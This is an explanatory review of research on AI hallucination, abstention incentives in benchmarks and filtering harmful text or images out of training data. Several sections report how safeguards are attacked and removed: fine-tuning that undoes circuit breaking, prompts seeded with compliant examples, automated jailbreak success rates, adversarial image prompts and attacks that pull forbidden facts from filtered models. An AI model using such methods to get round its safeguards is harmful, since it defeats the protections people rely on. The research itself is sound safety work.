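Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to exams on which students bluff because blanks score nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing invented details.

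If a developer trains one model with abstention examples and another without them, and keeps whichever scores higher on benchmarks that reward guessing over abstaining, they will tend to keep the one that guesses. Connecting the model to a search engine does not change the incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The remedy proposed in the paper is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

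p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Some school examinations have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The paper argues that adding a few special hallucination tests would not be enough, because developers would still compete on the ordinary ones.

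### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, does penalise wrong answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

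wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

This rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

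A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded its lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion parameters. The rates also do not show how much of the difference between models comes from training data, since developers can encourage abstention in other ways, such as reinforcement learning that penalises wrong answers.

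Models also guess when a question lacks information they need. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the key name. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led instead referred to "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Right answers fell from 59.9% of all replies to 31.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, so a user could rarely tell from the wording that an answer was a guess.

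### Fewer errors or fewer answers

How much abstention helps depends on how often the model would otherwise have been right. On average, abstaining on 100 questions about strangers' birthdays avoids more than 99 wrong answers and loses less than one right answer, while abstaining on 100 questions that the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly avoids 40 wrong answers and loses 60 right ones.

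Results from successive models suggest that developers can remove many wrong guesses with little loss of accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a guessing rate of 88% for that model in November 2025. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a rate 38 percentage points lower for its successor. According to Artificial Analysis, accuracy was 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers therefore fell from about 39 to about 23, and right answers fell by one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar change at OpenAI, where the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. These figures come from the earlier version of the test, which included some questions that had become too easy, so they are not directly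 comparable with those for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

There is more of a trade-off between models from different companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the newer version, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guessing rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% unanswered or partly answered. Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would score higher on a test that counts only right answers, but Carbon would be the better choice for a user if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

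Failing to answer a question can also do harm. A patient who asks for a safe dose and gets "I don't know" may ask a pharmacist, or may guess. Developers who report fewer false answers after adding abstention examples should also report how many correct answers were lost, particularly on questions the earlier model answered reliably.

Abstention is also poorly suited to rare-path failures. The paracetamol chatbot nearly always gives the right dose, so a rule to abstain when unsure would almost never apply to that question. To make its occasional wrong dose rarer, training has to make the right dose more probable relative to the wrong ones. Repeating the correct dose may do this, but fine-tuning on many similar but unfamiliar drugs could undo it.

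## What filtering harmful text out of pretraining data changes

Repetition and abstention training address false answers but do little about accurate, harmful ones, such as a working guide to writing a phishing email. For those, a developer can filter harmful text out of the pretraining data.

How well filtering works depends partly on whether the developer wants to remove a capability or a propensity. A capability is something a model can do, such as explaining how a vaccine works. A propensity is something it tends to do, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Explaining a vaccine takes specialised knowledge that relatively few documents contain, while an insult takes only common words.

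### How a filter works and how it fails

Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several large developers have mentioned filtering theirs, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The researchers described their own procedure in detail. They wanted a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, and they used 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as examples of such knowledge. These papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

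The first stage used a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, and a second pass dropped terms irrelevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the 410 million web documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the data without further checks.

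The second stage was a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scored each chunk of every remaining document from 0 to 1, and the filter removed a document if any of its chunks scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold very low, at 0.0105, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping harmful text. In the data for the last part of pretraining, this threshold removed about 5% of documents, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5. The whole procedure took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

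Every filter keeps some harmful text and removes some harmless text. Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a filter catches 98% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 9,800 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, and leaves 200 harmful ones in the data. Its recall, the share of harmful documents it catches, is 98%, but its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is only about 17%.

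O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision between 44% and 58%, depending on the test. The tests were hard because the harmless examples included general biology papers and, in one version, web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocked terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the filter must have removed a good deal of ordinary medical text. Even with 98% recall, if 1% of the 410 million documents had been relevant, about 80,000 of them would have stayed in.

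The effect of the remaining documents on a model's answers depends on what else the data contains. Let h be the share of harmful replies among all the replies to some request in the data, and let r be the filter's recall. If the filter removes no harmless replies, the harmful share afterwards is

h(1 − r) / (1 − hr).

With h = 10% and r = 98%, the harmful share falls to about 0.2%. A calibrated model would give a harmful reply about once in 450 draws, so the filter would turn a fairly common failure into a rare-path failure. But if every reply in the data is harmful (h = 100%), the share stays at 100% unless the filter catches everything. The model might learn too little from the few remaining documents to give a useful answer, but it would have no harmless reply to learn instead. Real models also generalise from related text, so the formula is only a rough guide.

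### Removing a field of knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter used only the blocklist and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the last part. They used an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data as the comparison.

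The researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three other language models all got 32% of the questions right without seeing the question text. After the researchers removed those questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered model 35%. In a harder format, where the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered model 24%, which is no better than guessing. Filtering barely changed the average score on four general tests, which went from 56.1% to 55.5%.

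The unfiltered model was weak compared with Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore cannot show how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise know that much.

The filtered models' main advantage was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and several hundred training steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the papers used to define the filter's target, and the models still resisted relearning the missing knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not change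 the filtered models' scores.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call careful curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release. It can still be removed with enough effort. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more, so the main obstacle may be finding good data. The question sets and papers that O'Brien's team relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

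Filtering also did not stop the models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each question with and without the summary. Given the summary, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore give answers it could not give alone. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

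This limitation can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, such as vaccine laboratories.

The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the papers to contain wrong facts, then mixed these versions into the last part of pretraining. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the weapons questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better on the tests.

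### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either remove the harmless parts of a mixed document or keep the harmful parts. Even short harmful passages can matter, because language models can learn from them. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a test case and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related biology.

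Their classifier read the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. They tested two ways of using its labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but training does not reward it for predicting them. In the second method, the filter also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. To compare token and document filtering, they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained models with 521 million parameters on the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

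The study measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more training computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. Both figures grew with model size. The models in the study differed in training computation by a factor of only about 100, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the trend below the smallest model trained.

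The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their science and humanities scores did not noticeably fall. Restoring medical ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, so results from models of this size may overstate the protection in much larger ones.

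When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove far more text and training a larger model on the rest, but this also somewhat reduces the model's general ability.

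The filtered models still tried to answer medical questions, but an automatic judge rated their answers at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another gave a fluent but false account of dry lips. This is a shifted failure, since the model can no longer give accurate medical information and is more likely to give false information. Wrong instructions may be welcome if the subject is weapons, but on the paracetamol question, a model without medical knowledge would probably name a wrong dose far more often than one time in 10,000.

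A developer can teach a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models trained with token replacement refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token filtering makes refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it has not. For the same reason, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it refuse those on infectious disease and answer those on neurology.

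### Harmful skills that overlap with useful ones

Medicine is a fairly self-contained subject, but some dangerous skills share much of their content with useful ones. Software attackers and defenders both need to read unfamiliar code and find its mistakes, so a filter that removed the attacker's skill could also remove the defender's.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit such intertwined capabilities. They cite a 2025 test in which filtering failed on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They could not determine why it failed there but worked elsewhere, partly because developers seldom publish how much data they removed.

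### Filtering toxic text

Researchers studied toxic language before dangerous knowledge. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public datasets. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents with the Perspective API, a Google classifier that detects insults, threats and obscenity, and removed those above a threshold. The loosest threshold kept 98% of the documents and the strictest kept 61%.

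Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on examples of toxic and harmless posts. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic documents. Strict filtering also lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%, though this may be because it removed so much data.

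The same classifier chose the documents to remove and judged most of the models' output. Any kind of abuse that it misses would stay in the training data and also go uncounted in the output, so the measured improvement may be larger than the real one.

Longpre and colleagues also tested quality filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia, books and other well-edited sources. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of documents improved question answering by 2.5% on average, despite the smaller dataset. Quality filtering also made models better at recognising toxicity but made their own output more toxic.

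Books partly explain this. They scored highly for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, and removing them reduced toxic output. Removing Wikipedia, only about 2% of the data, increased it. But removing the highest-quality documents also made models more toxic, so the researchers concluded that a single quality score could not explain the effect. A developer who filters for quality to get more accurate answers may therefore make abusive ones more common.

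### Adding toxic text to make a model easier to control

The models that Longpre and colleagues tested for toxic output had received no safety training. Most people use models after post-training, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether filtering helps or hurts models that have been through it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The toxic share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Because every model trained on the same clean text, differences between them could not come from a loss of good data. The researchers trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

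They then used activation steering to push the models away from toxicity during generation. The table shows the average toxicity of the replies to two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100, and the models' loss on ordinary text. This loss rises when steering damages their language ability.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
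|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 10% toxic text was clearly more toxic than the clean model without steering, but less toxic at every steering strength. Part of this advantage disappears after accounting for how much steering damaged each model's language. Medium steering of the toxic-data model raised the loss about as much as strong steering of the clean one. Compared at those strengths, the toxic-data model was much less toxic on the first set of prompts (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly more toxic on the second (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage was clearer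 under weak steering, where it was less toxic on both sets and had a lower loss than the clean model under medium steering. Above 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean one.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to how a model stores concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share space. If toxic text is rare in training, the model's representation of toxicity overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. More examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of an under-represented pattern. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers detected toxic text from the model's internal values about one percentage point more accurately on average when the model had been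 trained on 25% toxic text.

The benefit also appeared after preference training, a common kind of post-training that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Toxicity on the second set of prompts was then 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the model with 10% toxic data. Ordinary fine-tuning left the two models close together on the same prompts, lowering the toxic-data model's score from 46.1 to 25.8 and the clean model's from 31.2 to 28.0. Evidence about deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the toxic-data model and 46% for the clean one, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance.

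Steering works only while the developer controls the model, because someone who downloads it can switch steering off and use the more toxic of the two models. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has a stronger reason to filter than one who offers the model only through its own website.

### Rewriting harmful text and when to introduce it

Developers can also keep harmful text but change its form. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used data in which a language model had rewritten harmful web pages to explain why the content was dangerous. The model had turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Some of the harmful text also had a special tag marking it as unsafe.

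The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten material at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and used only safe text before that point. They trained a fourth model only on safe text, as with complete filtering. With ordinary sampling, the fourth model was the least safe of the base models when asked to continue harmful prompts, and the models given the material after 20% or 60% were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which can accidentally weaken safety training, the model given the material after 20% of training did best.

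Another way of generating text changed the models' ranking. It produced several candidate replies at once and dropped those that the model was most likely to mark with the unsafe tag. This worked best when the tagged material had been present from the start of training, probably because the model had had longer to learn what the tag meant. The four models differed little in general ability.

The experiment compares filtering with filtering plus carefully rewritten material, so it does not show that raw harmful text makes models safer. The models that started earlier also saw more of the rewritten text, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more rewritten text did not consistently make models safer. The results fit Qi and colleagues' finding that models trained on examples of harmful openings learned to recover from them.

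### Whole fields and simple tendencies

Casper and colleagues reviewed the research on filtering and concluded that removing text about entire fields of science or engineering can give a model durable safeguards. They concluded that removing text on narrow scientific topics, or text linked to simpler propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not. Their evidence came mostly from studies published in 2025, including *Deep Ignorance*, which Casper and O'Brien had led themselves.

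Rathi and Radford later supported the conclusion about whole fields, working independently on a different subject with a different method. It may not hold for every field, since Casper and colleagues leave open whether it holds for hacking. The success of filtering may depend more on whether the model can rebuild the ability from the remaining text than on the breadth of the subject. On that account, medical knowledge is easy to remove because little else in the data contains it. Hacking and insults would probably be hard to remove, because ordinary programming text supplies much of what hacking requires and the words used in insults appear throughout the data. If a model can infer missing facts from related ones, this would also explain why filtering fails on narrow topics.

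Filtering can reduce a model's propensity for toxic output, but the improvement may hold up poorly under attack. Filtering made base models less toxic in experiments by Longpre and colleagues, and the clean model that Li and colleagues trained was less toxic than their others until they applied steering. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two small models from another team that had gone through the same kind of post-training, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted hostile fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it, but that this does not apply to precise knowledge.

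Apart from the difference in subject, the propensity studies used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and judged their free-form replies, while *Deep Ignorance* used a larger model and multiple-choice questions. None of these experiments removed both a field of knowledge and a propensity from the same model, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

These studies also measured failures common enough to show up in a few hundred or a few thousand answers. O'Brien and colleagues tested the two small models with 250 harmful requests. Even if a model had refused all 250, its true failure rate could have been as high as 1.2%. A test of that size could not reliably detect the effect of a filter that cut harmful replies from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, or of one that made them slightly more common. Showing that a filter makes rare harmful answers rarer would require sampling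 as heavily as Angell and colleagues did, on models that differ only in their pretraining data. The test would also have to count the harmful answers that a model can assemble from harmless text, which no filter removes.

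## Harmful outputs from models whose training data contained none

A model whose training data contains no harmful examples may still produce harmful outputs by combining things it learned from harmless ones. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a text-to-image model by training copies that differed only in how much unsafe material was in their data. One copy's training set excluded every image that the researchers' filter flagged.

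### One image model and seven training sets

The researchers began with 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators. They checked each one with LlavaGuard, an automatic judge that covers nine kinds of unsafe content, including violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. It flagged about 96,000 images, or 1.2%. They made six more training sets from this collection. One left out every flagged image, two repeated flagged images to raise their share, and three were smaller sets with a chosen share of flagged images. They trained a separate model with 1.2 billion parameters on the full collection and on each of the six other sets, with identical settings and the same number of training steps.

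Each finished model made one image for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were ordinary and 9,000 were adversarial, meant to draw out an unsafe image. LlavaGuard scored the images, and three other automatic judges checked them. The researchers also fine-tuned every model on a small set of safe images and tested it again.

| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning on safe images |
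|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |

Unsafe outputs rose with the share of unsafe training images, quickly at first and then slowly. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

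unsafe outputs (%) ≈ 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16),

where p is the percentage of unsafe training images. The fraction equals one half when p is 1.2, so an unsafe share of only 1.2% already causes half of the largest rise the curve allows. Partial filtering of a heavily contaminated dataset would therefore achieve little. A developer who removed half of the unsafe images from the 9.6% set could expect an improvement of about one percentage point, and would gain most of the benefit only by removing nearly all the rest. The curve rests on just four different shares, so its exact shape is uncertain.

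The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when the training set had 7.9 million images and 26.2% when it had one million. When the unsafe share stayed at 1.2%, cutting the set from 7.9 million to one million images made no statistically significant difference. The set of 100,000 did worse, probably because it had too little variety.

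A higher share also means that the model trains on unsafe images more often, since every model trained for the same number of steps. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a set with 0.6% unsafe images. Doubling the training raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A calibrated model would behave this way, because longer training does not change the frequencies in its data.

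The researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each from different random starting points, and the average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%, respectively. The five 0% models ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, so a gap of two or three points between two single runs may be due to chance.

Some kinds of unsafe image had a much larger effect than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the rise between the 0% and 1.2% models. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the share of unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to draw nudity, but that whether a scene is hateful depends more on context.

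### What remained at zero

The model trained without any flagged images still gave unsafe outputs for 16.6% of the prompts, so removing flagged images could not by itself lower the rate any further. To find the cause, Friedrich and colleagues changed one part of the set-up at a time.

The filter might have missed unsafe images, so the researchers ran the three other judges over the collection and kept only the 6.69 million images that all four considered safe. The floor fell to 13.6%. The drop may be partly chance, but the stricter filter also did better in a second comparison. With 769,000 images in each set, the floor was 13.8% when all four judges had approved the images and 15.3% when only LlavaGuard had.

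At least two of the three extra judges flagged 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard passed. On the researchers' curve, a share that size could add four or five percentage points. Missed images could therefore explain the fall from 16.6% to 13.6%, but not the 13.6% that remained.

The floor rose to 23.1% when the researchers trained the model on 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard had passed, so the use of generated images does not seem to explain the floor either. The smaller size of this set probably does not explain the increase, since training on only 769,000 generated images had given a floor of 15.3%.

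The text encoder, which converts a prompt into the numbers that guide the picture, made the largest difference. The researchers used encoders already trained on other data and kept them unchanged during training. When the training data contained no unsafe images, the rate of unsafe outputs was 16.6% with the standard encoder, T5-Gemma, 14.7% with CLIP, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to drop unsafe associations. SafeCLIP also lowered the rate from 20.6% to 13.0% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, so a developer can combine a safer encoder with filtering.

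The text encoder did not account for all the unsafe outputs that remained after the training images were filtered. Friedrich and colleagues computed the average difference between T5-Gemma's outputs for unsafe and safe prompts, then removed that component while the model was generating images. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%. A model three times as large, trained on the same filtered images, had an unsafe rate of 16.3%, so size also made little difference.

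By elimination, the researchers attribute the rest of the floor to the image-generating part of the model, particularly its ability to compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. They did not observe this directly. Some of the floor may also come from the judges. Two judges flagged 9.2% of the 0% model's images and another flagged 19.3%, so the floor depends heavily on the definition of "unsafe". LlavaGuard's categories include disasters and emergencies, which a model could probably learn to draw from harmless pictures of fire, water and buildings.

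Judges can also flag pictures because they are badly drawn. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged between 29% and 34% of the 0% model's images, about twice the final rate. The model had been trained on no flagged images by then either, so crude or distorted pictures are a likely explanation.

*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing eleven categories of content, including weapons, children and copyrighted characters, from a collection of web images. An automatic labeller found at least one of these categories in about 38% of the images. A model trained on the whole collection drew the requested item for 56.4% of prompts that explicitly asked for something in these categories. A model trained only on the remaining images did so for 5.9%, though missed labels or false alarms may account for part of that figure.

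The larger cut to the training data also lowered the model's score on a benchmark of ordinary prompts from 84.2 to 79.3, whereas Friedrich and colleagues, who removed only 1.2% of their images, measured no loss of quality.

In another experiment, Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained models on only the 131 classes of dogs and related animals in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted by main object. When asked for objects from the other 869 classes, the models drew them recognisably at most 2% of the time. Pictures of dogs give a model little to build a garbage truck from, whereas many unsafe scenes consist of people, objects and poses that also appear in ordinary pictures.

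### Ordinary prompts and repeated draws

In *No Safe Dose*, the models differed only on adversarial prompts, where the unsafe rate was 18.3% for the 0% model and 29.2% for the 9.6% model. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, all seven models had unsafe rates between 0.5% and 1.5%, with no relation to their training data. Friedrich and colleagues treat this rate of about 1% as false alarms by the classifier.

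The overall rates are therefore high mainly because 90% of the prompts were adversarial. If only 1% of the prompts sent to an image service were adversarial, and ordinary prompts never failed, the service would give unsafe images for about 0.18% of all prompts with the 0% model and 0.29% with the 9.6% model. Friedrich and colleagues also describe the 1.2% model's 20.6% unsafe rate as a 17-fold amplification of the unsafe share in its training data. This is misleading, because the model trained without any flagged images already had a rate of 16.6%.

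These false alarms would also hide any rare-path failures on ordinary prompts. If unsafe training images had raised the true failure rate on those prompts from one in a million to one in 10,000, the results would have looked the same.

The researchers drew 16 images from the 0% model for each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts, no image was unsafe, while 40% gave an unsafe image in some draws and 2% in every draw. Overall, 15.6% of the images were unsafe, so prompts in the 40% group failed in about a third of draws on average. Most of these failures were too common to count as rare-path. Prompts that never failed in the test could still have rare-path failures, since even a prompt with a 17% failure probability has a 5% chance of passing 16 draws.

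### Fine-tuning on safe images

Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive images that all four judges had rated safe, but unsafe outputs became more common for every model. The 0% model's rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, about the same as the 5% model's rate before fine-tuning. The rates for the other three models trained on roughly eight million images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Filtering still helped, but the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

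The fine-tuning ran for 20,000 steps, so the model trained on each image about 1,600 times. When the researchers repeated this with the SafeCLIP model, its pictures became so distorted that the judge flagged them, so they tried a run of only 1,000 steps. The standard model's rate again rose by 8.7 points, which suggests that distortion did not cause the original increase. The SafeCLIP model's rate rose by about as much, from 9.2% to 18.6%, though it remained safer than the standard model.

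The image models had no safety training for fine-tuning to remove, unlike the language models that Sam and colleagues fine-tuned. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on attractive pictures made the image models more capable and their images more realistic, which would also make the models better at fulfilling unsafe requests. They did not test this explanation.

### Assembling harm from harmless facts

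In a small experiment with handwritten digits, an image model combined features that never appeared together in its training data. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained it on thin versions of 0 to 4 and on both thin and thick versions of 5 to 9, and it could then draw thick versions of 0 to 4. The researchers wanted this result and had designed the model to learn thickness separately from the digits. Combining a harmless person with a harmless object to make a violent scene would take the same kind of ability.

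Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, looked for composition in text. (They are not the team that added 4chan posts to a model's training data.) To control every fact, they invented a medical world, MedSafetyWorld, with 10,000 drugs and 1,500 health effects, some of them harmful, such as heart failure. They then generated training text about which drugs cause which effects.

A statement in this world can run forwards, from a drug to its effect, or backwards, from an effect to a drug that causes it. Li and colleagues treat forward statements as harmless even when the effect is harmful, because patients need to know about side effects. They also accept backward statements about harmless effects, such as which drug lowers blood pressure. They forbid only backward statements about harmful effects, because a reader could learn from them how to cause those effects.

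The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text. They then fine-tuned them to answer acceptable questions and refuse forbidden ones, and all of the models refused forbidden questions when asked directly. Finally, they attacked each model both during use and through further fine-tuning on harmless examples. An attack succeeded if the model correctly named a drug that causes the harmful effect.

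When Li and colleagues removed every forbidden statement from the pretraining data, the attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time during use and 43.2% after fine-tuning. Guessing can't explain these rates. On average, about 13 of the 10,000 drugs cause a given effect on their own, so a drug picked at random would be right about once in 750 attempts. The model could answer forbidden questions because it had learned the harmful facts in the forward direction and had learned from the harmless effects how to reverse a statement.

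Rewriting the forbidden statements succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 62.0% for deleting them. The rewritten statements described the harmful effect as dangerous, but they probably still linked it to the drug. Rewriting may have worked better for Sam and colleagues because it replaced the worst web pages with refusals, which removed the harmful details.

Li and colleagues then removed every statement that mentioned a harmful effect, in either direction. The success rates fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on acceptable questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%. They conclude that the model had too little data left to answer acceptable questions well.

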